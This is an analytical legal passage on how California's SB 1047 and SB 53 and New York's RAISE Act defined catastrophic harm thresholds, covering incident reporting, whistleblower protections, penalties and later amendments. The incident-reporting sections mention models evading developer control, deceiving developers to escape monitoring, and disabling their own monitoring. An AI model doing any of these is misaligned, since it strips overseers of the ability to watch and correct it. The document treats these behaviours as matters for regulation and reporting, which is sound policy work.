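| Inflation adjustment | None | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2026 |

Through all of this the $500 million stayed the same. The Senate Judiciary Committee called the level of "potential carnage" substantial but did not explain why it should be $500 million and not $100 million or $5 billion. (Some AI companies had also put figures on harm in their own safety policies.)

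### What the definition controlled

Nearly every duty in the bill depended on critical harm. The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to explain how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of such harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance each year.

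If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The Assembly privacy committee strengthened this ban in June. The earlier draft told developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, and the committee worried, based on Merriam-Webster's definition, that they would only have to try their best not to release it. The bill did not create a licensing system. Wiener stressed in testimony transcribed by CalMatters that developers would not need the government's permission to build or release a model. The developer would judge the risk first, and the Attorney General could dispute that judgment in court.

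The bill set a threshold for damage but did not say how probable that damage had to be for the risk to be unreasonable. A developer could accept that an attack with its model might do $600 million of damage and still argue that a one-in-a-thousand chance of it was reasonable. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have weighed four factors: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive. The comparison with other developers would have given each company a reason to match its rivals, but it would have helped little if all of them were careless.

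#### Incident reports

A developer had to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. An incident had only to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. Nobody had to be hurt. It could do so in one of four ways:

- the model behaved autonomously, other than at a user's request;
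- someone stole, misused or gained unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or the weights escaped or went out by accident;
- technical or administrative controls critically failed;
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable critical harm.

Under SB 1047, if someone stole the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer would have had three days to report the theft, even if no one had yet been harmed. This requirement was similar to the European chemical-accident rules, which require reports of large leaks even when no one is injured, and broader than SB 53's later definition of a reportable incident.

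The threshold still limited which incidents developers would have had to report. The theft of a model with no plausible route to mass casualties or $500 million of damage would not have increased the risk of critical harm, so the developer would not have had to report it. The February bill, by contrast, counted the theft of any covered model's weights as an incident.

#### Suits by the Attorney General

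The bill required developers to prevent critical harm, but it set a much lower threshold for civil penalties. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty if a violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or if it posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, so a single injury would have been enough. If a developer skipped the required assessment and its model then helped someone kill three people, the state could have sought a penalty by proving that the skipped assessment caused the deaths, without showing that three deaths were "mass casualties".

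Even a catastrophe with thousands of victims would not have made a developer liable under the bill unless the developer had broken one of its duties. Under the nuclear liability waivers, by contrast, liability does not depend on fault.

The bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million, which are small compared with the damage from a $500 million disaster. The bill would also have let the Attorney General seek an injunction, monetary damages and punitive damages.

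#### Employees who report danger

The bill protected employees who gave information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe it showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This protection also covered reports about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill. An employee worried about a cheap model with dangerous biological capabilities would have had to consider the harm threshold but not the computing threshold.

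### Vagueness and the catch-all

Industry groups opposed the bill from the start. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" in a notice on the April hearing (CalChamber, 2024) and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. A coalition led by the Chamber also complained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that assessing a "hazardous capability" was novel. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm" and many inconceivable ones, because of threats it described as speculative fiction.

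The committee answered that the bill concerned only enormous harms, and that leading AI researchers and the heads of the main AI companies had publicly warned of such dangers. It also noted that several of those companies had promised the White House to test their models before release. But it partly accepted the criticism that the bill was vague, because it thought the word "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions and standards that people might struggle to interpret the bill.

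The opponents won on one point, their argument that a developer could not rule out a hazardous capability before training because nobody could test a model that did not yet exist. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that developers only had to determine whether they could rule it out, and that those who couldn't were free to train the model with safeguards. The Assembly privacy committee still found the arrangement confusing and removed it.

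Opponents focused less on the size of the threshold. In the letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, only the Future of Life Institute objected to the $500 million figure. It supported the bill but thought the figure was too high. When OpenAI came out against the bill in August, Wiener replied that its letter "doesn't criticize a single provision" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

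Chamber of Progress's complaint about inconceivable harms was exaggerated for the weapons and cyberattack categories, since a developer could study, for example, how a model might help with a nerve agent. The complaint had some merit for the catch-all category of "other grave harms". To study those, a developer would first have to decide what they were, and then whether they were comparable in severity to an undefined number of casualties.

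There is also a good argument for the clause. The legislators were writing about models that did not yet exist, and their list had gaps they knew about, such as the radioactive port. A court could quite naturally have called several billion dollars of damage and the closure of a city's harbour a grave harm to public safety of comparable severity. Courts also tend to read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed, so the clause would have been hard to stretch to job losses or biased hiring software.

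An open-ended category, like a low threshold, is easier to justify for a reporting requirement than for a ban. The drafters could have applied the catch-all only to reports and assessments and limited the release ban to the specific categories, but they used one definition for all of these provisions.

### Liability for what users do

The California Chamber of Commerce also argued that liability should rest with the user who intends harm, not with a developer that could not foresee or block every misuse. It was especially concerned about open models, which anyone can download and alter. An early draft of the bill required developers to be able to shut down a model and all its copies, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it.

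The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. In August, Wiener replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Calvin described this as the most common standard in existing tort law, which lets injured people sue those who wrongly harm them. He said the phrase "materially enabled" was meant to protect the original developer from liability if a criminal altered a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Wiener also dropped the threat of perjury charges over compliance statements and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or imminent risk.

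These changes answered the Chamber's worry about unforeseeable misuse better than its claim that only the user should pay. Under the final text, a developer that took reasonable care had a defence if a terrorist later used its model, but one that ignored clear test results had a weak defence, even though it was the terrorist who meant to kill. The Chamber's rule would have protected the careless developer too, leaving the damages to a terrorist, who could rarely pay $500 million.

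### The veto

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. It passed the final version by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope threshold. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

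In his veto message, Newsom did not mention mass casualties, the $500 million figure, the catch-all or the liability rules. He did not reject the bill's aim, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

One of Newsom's objections bears on the harm threshold, though he did not make the connection. He complained that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. A customer-service chatbot built on a covered model would have come under the bill, but the developer's duties concerned only critical harm. The harm threshold excluded errors such as misquoting a refund policy, which would cause far less than $500 million in damage. Newsom did not discuss whether the threshold was adequate to exclude such errors.

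Supporters of the bill thought that Newsom's alternative, regulating how AI is used, would come too late. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that if developers build dangerous systems unsafely, the state has no way to enforce rules on what users do with them. The argument is persuasive for a model that anyone can download, but less so for one that runs only on the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut users off.

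According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help the state develop "workable guardrails". Newsom's veto message gave Wiener reasons to rethink which models a new bill should cover, but no reason to change or drop the harm threshold.

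## The drafting of California's SB 53, 2025

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had reworked SB 1047 a year earlier, considered the new bill for a second time on 11 September 2025, less than three weeks before Newsom signed it. The staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), summarises the three risk classes of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and gives examples. They include bots that posed as real people on Reddit to change users' minds, students who used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and the danger that a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt both health care and finance.

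Wiener's bill covered a small part of this range. It included two malicious uses, weapons and cyberattacks, and one malfunction, loss of control. It left out fake images, cloned voices, political manipulation, unreliable answers, bias and all systemic risks. The legislature's findings, which open the act, likewise refer to catastrophic risks from malicious uses and malfunctions but not to systemic risks.

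The committee justified the bill's list of capabilities with advice from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after the veto and Wiener gave as the basis for SB 53. The report advised concentrating on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee argued that each listed capability would once have required an expert. A search engine can lead someone to a page about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine many such pages and guide the person through making a new pathogen.

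Marginal risk is a good reason to cover weapons and large cyberattacks, but a weaker one for theft and assault, which have never required much expertise. For those crimes, the committee relied on models' ability to act with little human prompting. Marginal risk also doesn't explain why the bill omits mass persuasion, since the same analysis cites evidence that chatbots can persuade people better than humans do. It is also irrelevant to how many deaths or how much damage the definition should require.

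### From 100 people to 50

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In April it was still about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and it protected employees who reported "critical risks", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 in May. On 8 July, when the bill was in the Assembly, Wiener added provisions on safety documents and incident reports and changed "critical risk" to "catastrophic risk".

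The July definition required death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, observed that this "high threshold" would capture only the most dire situations. Wiener had agreed to amendments, listed later in the same document, that lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

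The committee's staff spent several pages explaining amendments on audits, penalties, company revenue and incident reports, but did not explain the halved casualty figure, which appears without comment in the marked-up text. The September analysis gives no reason for it either, and nobody raised it at the September hearing, which CalMatters transcribed in *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The $1 billion figure is also unexplained.

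Lowering the threshold to 50 was probably not a concession to industry, because it brings more risks within the definition. The change also came well before the last round of bargaining. An Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), already uses 50. No supporter or opponent asked for a different number in the letters printed in the committee's two analyses.

### The late changes

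Most later amendments narrowed the bill. At the September hearing, Wiener said he had worked on them with Newsom's administration and other stakeholders. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the committee that the last round of amendments resulted from those negotiations.

Wiener changed the definition of harm and dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030. He also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

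| | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Damage | More than $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, leaving out falls in equity value |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same |
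| Cyberattacks | The model carries out or assists an attack | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer or user | The same |
| Exclusions | None | Public information; lawful federal activity; some harm involving other software |

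The July text defined catastrophic risk partly through a separate term, "dangerous capability", which covered what a model could do. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that the bill's overlapping terms were confusing. Wiener moved the list of capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and deleted the separate term.

This change tidied the text but also removed a duty. The July committee amendments would have required a developer to publish the thresholds it used to decide whether a model had a dangerous capability, regardless of the likely number of victims. The enacted law requires this only for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

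The trade groups also objected to the phrase "assist in a cyberattack", because it also fits ordinary software. The enacted text covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the cyberattack category does not apply, regardless of how many patients die. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack if the model supplied precise instructions.

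Wiener also dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which the same groups had said contradicted "single incident". Under the July text, linked attacks could have met the threshold through their combined harm. Under the enacted text, someone would first have to show that the attacks were a "single incident", a term the statute doesn't define.

The committee approved the amended bill by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it by 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

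### The enacted definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. A catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- the risk is "foreseeable and material";
- something the developer does with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) would "materially contribute" to the harm;
- the harm is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss;
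- the harm arises from a single incident;
- in that incident, the model does something on the definition's conduct list.

#### Probability and causation

The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". Like SB 1047, it sets no minimum probability, so a developer and the Attorney General could agree on the likely death toll of an attack and still disagree about whether the risk is foreseeable and material.

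A court could look to securities law, where judges decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability and its size. Under that test, a small chance of a very large attack could count as material. But SB 53 does not require courts to use that test.

The trade association Chamber of Progress argued in July that the definition lacked "clear and objective thresholds". This was wrong about the definition as a whole, which then included thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. The association also wrongly attributed the phrase "materially likely" to the definition. But the definition did lack a clear and objective threshold for probability, and Wiener's later amendments did not add one.

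"Materially contribute" is also undefined. The phrase seems to allow for several causes, so a model need not be the main one. Because the definition covers storage, a developer may have to consider what thieves could do with a model it never released. The trade groups asked Wiener to exempt developers from responsibility for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified, but the enacted text has no such exemption. If another company removes a model's safeguards and an attack follows, a court would have to decide whether the original developer's work still contributed materially.

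#### Deaths, injuries and property

The casualty threshold is 51 people. On the most natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. A developer could argue that they should be counted separately, but the legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally, which favours the combined total.

The committee's synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", leaving out serious injuries. Both floor analyses repeat the mistake. The body of the committee's analysis gives the definition correctly, but a member who read only the first page would have thought the threshold much higher than it was. An explosion that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would meet the statute's casualty threshold but fall far below the synopsis's. Courts sometimes consult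 committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but this statute explicitly includes the words "serious injury".

SB 53 refers to "serious injury" in its definition of catastrophic risk, "bodily injury" in its definition of reportable incidents and "serious physical injury" in its rule on urgent reports, but it defines none of these terms. To interpret "serious injury", a court might borrow from California's Penal Code, which counts concussion and broken bones as serious bodily injury. Or it might infer from the absence of the word "bodily" that severe psychological injury counts too. The choice could matter a great deal in an attack with few deaths and many traumatised survivors.

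Property may be tangible or intangible, so a theft of $1 billion in cryptocurrency would meet the dollar threshold, although it would still have to involve conduct on the list. Lost income is harder to classify. If a cyberattack stopped shops from taking card payments for a week, it isn't obvious that their lost sales would count as lost property.

Section 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, which is separate from the other exclusions, says that a loss in the value of equity doesn't count as damage to or loss of property. Shares are intangible property, and a large company's market value can fall by more than $1 billion in a day on bad news. Without this section, an incident that did little physical damage might have met the threshold through a fall in share prices alone.

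The property threshold applies to every kind of conduct on the list, which closes a gap in SB 1047. A weapons attack that contaminates a port but hurts few people now qualifies if it does more than $1 billion in property damage.

#### The conduct list and the exclusions

SB 53 lists three kinds of model behavior. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of the model's developer or user. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's catch-all for "other grave harms", so it doesn't cover a disaster outside these categories, however many people it kills.

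Evasion of control is the broadest part of the definition of catastrophic risk, because it requires neither a weapon nor a crime. Chamber of Progress called it highly abstract and warned that companies might face investigation over things a model could do but had not done. Its concern about uncertainty was reasonable, since the statute gives no technical criteria for evasion. But the evasion must still create a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a model that merely ignores an instruction to stop writing does not meet the definition.

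The definition also excludes risks from three sources:

- information from a model, if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data);
- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The exclusion for public information addresses a concern the same committee had raised about SB 1047, that the supposedly public information might itself have come from another advanced AI. A developer can't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. The exclusion also covers only information that is public in a "substantially similar form". If a model assembles a usable recipe for a toxin from steps scattered across 30 papers, the facts were already public, but arguably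 not in a similar form. This fits the committee's argument that frontier models are more dangerous than search engines because they can synthesise information.

The exclusion for other software adds very little. A risk already has to involve a material contribution from the developer's work on the model, and that requirement rules out most of what the clause excludes. The clause may reassure companies whose models run inside other people's products.

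### Duties that depend on the definition

SB 53 requires developers to publish and report information and to keep their commitments, but it doesn't forbid them from releasing a dangerous model. The law's definition of harm determines what many of these duties cover.

The main duty falls on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must each write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. The topics include how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and must publish any materially changed version, with the reasons for the change, within 30 days.

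A developer has to translate the statute's "more than 50 people" into something it can test in a model. The July committee analysis quoted examples of how companies already did this. Google had defined a "critical capability level" for cyberattacks partly by whether a model could cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. OpenAI's threshold for biology was whether a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. These tests measure capability, so the developer still has to estimate how many people the capability might hurt. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a method for this estimate, so developers can use different ones.

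A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers report basic facts that don't depend on the harm definition, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The July bill would also have required large developers to explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, but the enacted text omits this requirement.

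Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The July bill would have made these assessments public, but the summaries are now confidential. The trade groups still considered quarterly reporting unnecessary and worried that hackers might steal the documents.

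The statute also prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A false claim that a chatbot never gives bad medical advice would normally fall outside this section, because bad medical advice isn't a catastrophic risk, though ordinary consumer law might still apply.

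The definition also limits local government, because SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since January 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A high harm threshold works against developers here, since it leaves cities and counties freer to regulate smaller harms.

### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers, regardless of revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Members of the public may also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports. The enacted law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, most of them more narrowly than the July version of the bill did. The whistleblower rules, which are in the Labor Code, have their own definition.

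| Incident | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted reporting duty | Labor Code version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of model weights | Any case | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Any resulting harm | Any resulting harm | Any resulting harm |
| Loss of control of a model | Death, bodily injury or property damage | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury |
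| A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Any case | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July committee amendments added another kind of incident, in which a model first crosses one of its developer's own thresholds for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk. This would have warned the state before anyone was hurt, but the final text left out this category.

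The change to the rule on model weights is the most serious loss. Copying a model's weights does not itself injure anyone, so under the enacted text the developer has no duty to report a theft until it results in death or bodily injury. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the developer may never learn that the stolen model contributed to the harm. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

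The casualty threshold doesn't apply to thefts of weights or loss of control, where one injured person is enough. The statute doesn't define loss of control, so its scope is unclear. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had tried to get children to commit suicide and said such cases "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". One death can't meet the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk, so whether such a case had to be reported would probably depend on whether the model's behaviour amounted to a loss of control.

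Reports of materialised catastrophic risks depend on the threshold, but it isn't clear how. Suppose a developer foresees an attack that could kill 500 people, and the attack then kills 12. The developer could say that the catastrophic risk never materialised, because a catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of more than 50 casualties. The state could answer that the foreseen attack did materialise and was just less deadly than feared. The developer's reading is closer to the text, but the state's better suits the purpose of a reporting rule.

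Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before any harm has occurred. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model disables its own monitoring, for example, the developer must judge whether this made a disaster with more than 50 casualties more likely.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped to make a bioweapon. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the example does not seem to fit any of the four kinds, because a bioweapon that has not been released has killed no one and does not involve stolen model weights or deception. The statute therefore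 does not appear to require the developer to report it to the police.

### Employees who report danger

The whistleblower rules use the same figures of more than 50 people and $1 billion but apply them to more models. They refer to "foundation models" where the rest of the act refers to "frontier models", so the model itself doesn't need to meet a minimum for computing power. Wiener pointed this out at the September hearing. But the employer must still be a frontier developer, so an employee of a start-up that has never trained or begun training a frontier model isn't covered.

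The Labor Code also has the wider definition of incidents involving model weights, which includes property damage. This affects who is protected, because a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who guards against thefts of weights that would cause only financial loss could qualify. The definition doesn't widen the list of dangers that employees may report.

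In July, the bill's whistleblower protection covered employees generally, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September narrowed it, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Employees no longer covered can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report violations, but contractors who test models for a developer lost the special protection.

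A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53 without judging how many victims there could be. To report a danger that involves no violation, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The July text required only that the activities pose a catastrophic risk. The added wording makes it harder to report the risk of a purely financial disaster. A model that could autonomously steal $2 billion without injuring anyone may pose a catastrophic risk, but it is hard to call that a danger to public health or safety.

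The trade groups wanted a clearer test. They wrote that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, and that "specific and substantial danger" was inherently subjective. They still had doubts despite the $1 billion and 50-person figures, because an employee who finds worrying test results can only estimate the possible harm. The reasonable cause requirement still protects an employee whose sensible estimate turns out to be wrong.

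Large developers must also let covered employees report internally and anonymously. These reports need only be made in good faith, which is an easier standard to meet. The developer must update the employee on its investigation each month and normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if successful, recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

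### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

SB 53's civil penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, avoid false statements and report critical safety incidents, but the section on civil penalties doesn't mention them. SB 53 therefore sets no fine for a company with $400 million in revenue that conceals an incident.

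In July, the committee had proposed fines that depended partly on the danger a violation created. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have cost at most $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first offence. A knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophic risk would have cost up to $1 million, and up to $10 million if repeated. A material risk of one death was enough to reach the top tier, so the 50-person figure would rarely have mattered. The enacted penalty has no tiers, although a court could still consider danger to life when judging a violation's severity.

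As under SB 1047, a catastrophe is not itself a violation. A developer that publishes an adequate framework, follows it and reports on time owes no penalty, regardless of the number of deaths, though victims can still sue under other laws. If the developer did break its framework, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, a thousandth of the property damage threshold in the definition. The trade groups called the penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

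### Which figures the state reviews

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider international and federal thresholds, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that the company is covered. The department only advises, so the legislature would have to pass any change.

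The review covers the scope thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The July bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but it did not require anyone to revisit the harm figures either.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. The committee expected the computing power needed to build a dangerous model to fall as training becomes more efficient, which would make the scope threshold out of date. By contrast, 51 deaths will be as serious in 2035 as in 2025. But this argument doesn't apply to the $1 billion damage threshold, which, unlike SB 1047's $500 million, isn't adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion will be worth about $744 million in 2025 money after ten years, and the definition will include somewhat smaller disasters than the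 legislature chose to cover.

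## New York and Illinois adopt California's numbers, 2025–2026

On 12 June 2025, both houses of New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. The act set a harm threshold of 100 people and banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of harm on that scale. About a month later, California's legislators cut their own threshold to 50. By the end of March 2026, New York had replaced its threshold with California's and dropped the ban.

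### The RAISE Act as passed

The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property". The developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, in one of two ways:

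- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

The sponsors kept much of SB 1047's structure but replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number of casualties and left out the catch-all for other grave harms. They also applied the damage threshold to weapons, which SB 1047 had not done.

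Under a further rule, harm inflicted by someone misusing a model counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. Nearly every weapons case would involve such a person. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a nerve agent and killed 150 people, the developer could concede that somebody was bound to try this eventually and still argue that it was not a probable consequence of releasing a product that millions of people use for homework and email. The wording left room for that argument, though a court might have rejected it because it would leave the weapons category almost empty.

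The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. An earlier print from the New York State Senate counted harm caused by another person if the developer had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". It also covered crimes by a model acting with "limited" human intervention, a looser test than "no meaningful" intervention. Both prints set the threshold at 100 people.

The Act's strictest provision barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The Attorney General could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Like SB 1047's ban, the provision set a numerical threshold for the harm but not for its probability.

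### Hochul's rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature then change it. New York governors often sign bills this way, and the later change is called a chapter amendment. In her memorandum, Hochul complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

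The complaint was fair for some of the duties. The bill required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" without specifying them, and left developers to decide which risks were unreasonable. The complaint was weaker for the harm itself, which the bill defined with two figures. The replacement text is more specific in that it lists ten topics for developers to cover in a published framework, but its test for which risks count, "foreseeable and material", is no more precise than "unreasonable".

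The agreed changes went a good deal further than the "certain clarifications" described in Hochul's memorandum, which is quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer. The legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, where Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. They also secured a new oversight office and some firmer wording. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" catastrophic risk, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" that risk.

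The deal removed the release ban and the scope threshold based on computing costs. Revenue now determines which companies are large developers, so a start-up that spends billions of dollars of investors' money but sells little is exempt from the heaviest duties. Bores still said the deal had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

### Whether the original definition was ever in force

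The original Act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law and the date given in a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. The legislature passed the amendment on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article, substitutes a new one, and moves the effective date to 1 January 2027. The change of date applied immediately and no clause backdates it, so on a plain reading the 100-person definition and the release ban were in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an entry in an online tracker of technology laws, also records entry into force on 19 March, but it describes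 the amended duties and calls the time after that date a grace period.

Nobody seems to have intended this. If the Attorney General sued over a model released that week, the developer could argue that the legislature had postponed the whole Act before anyone enforced it. Neither version applies until January 2027.

### A lower threshold and a weaker law

The new article uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the minimum number of casualties has fallen from 100 to 51. The hypothetical cases below show what else changed.

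| Danger | Original Act | Amended Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model could give expert help with a weapon that would kill or injure 60 people | Below the threshold; the developer may release the model | Catastrophic risk; the developer must assess and disclose it but may release the model |
| The same, with 100 casualties | Critical harm; the developer may not release the model if the risk is unreasonable | The same duties as for 60 |
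| A model acting alone steals $1.2 billion at once | Covered | Covered |
| A model acting alone steals $100 million from each of 12 unconnected banks over a year | Arguably covered | Probably not a single incident |
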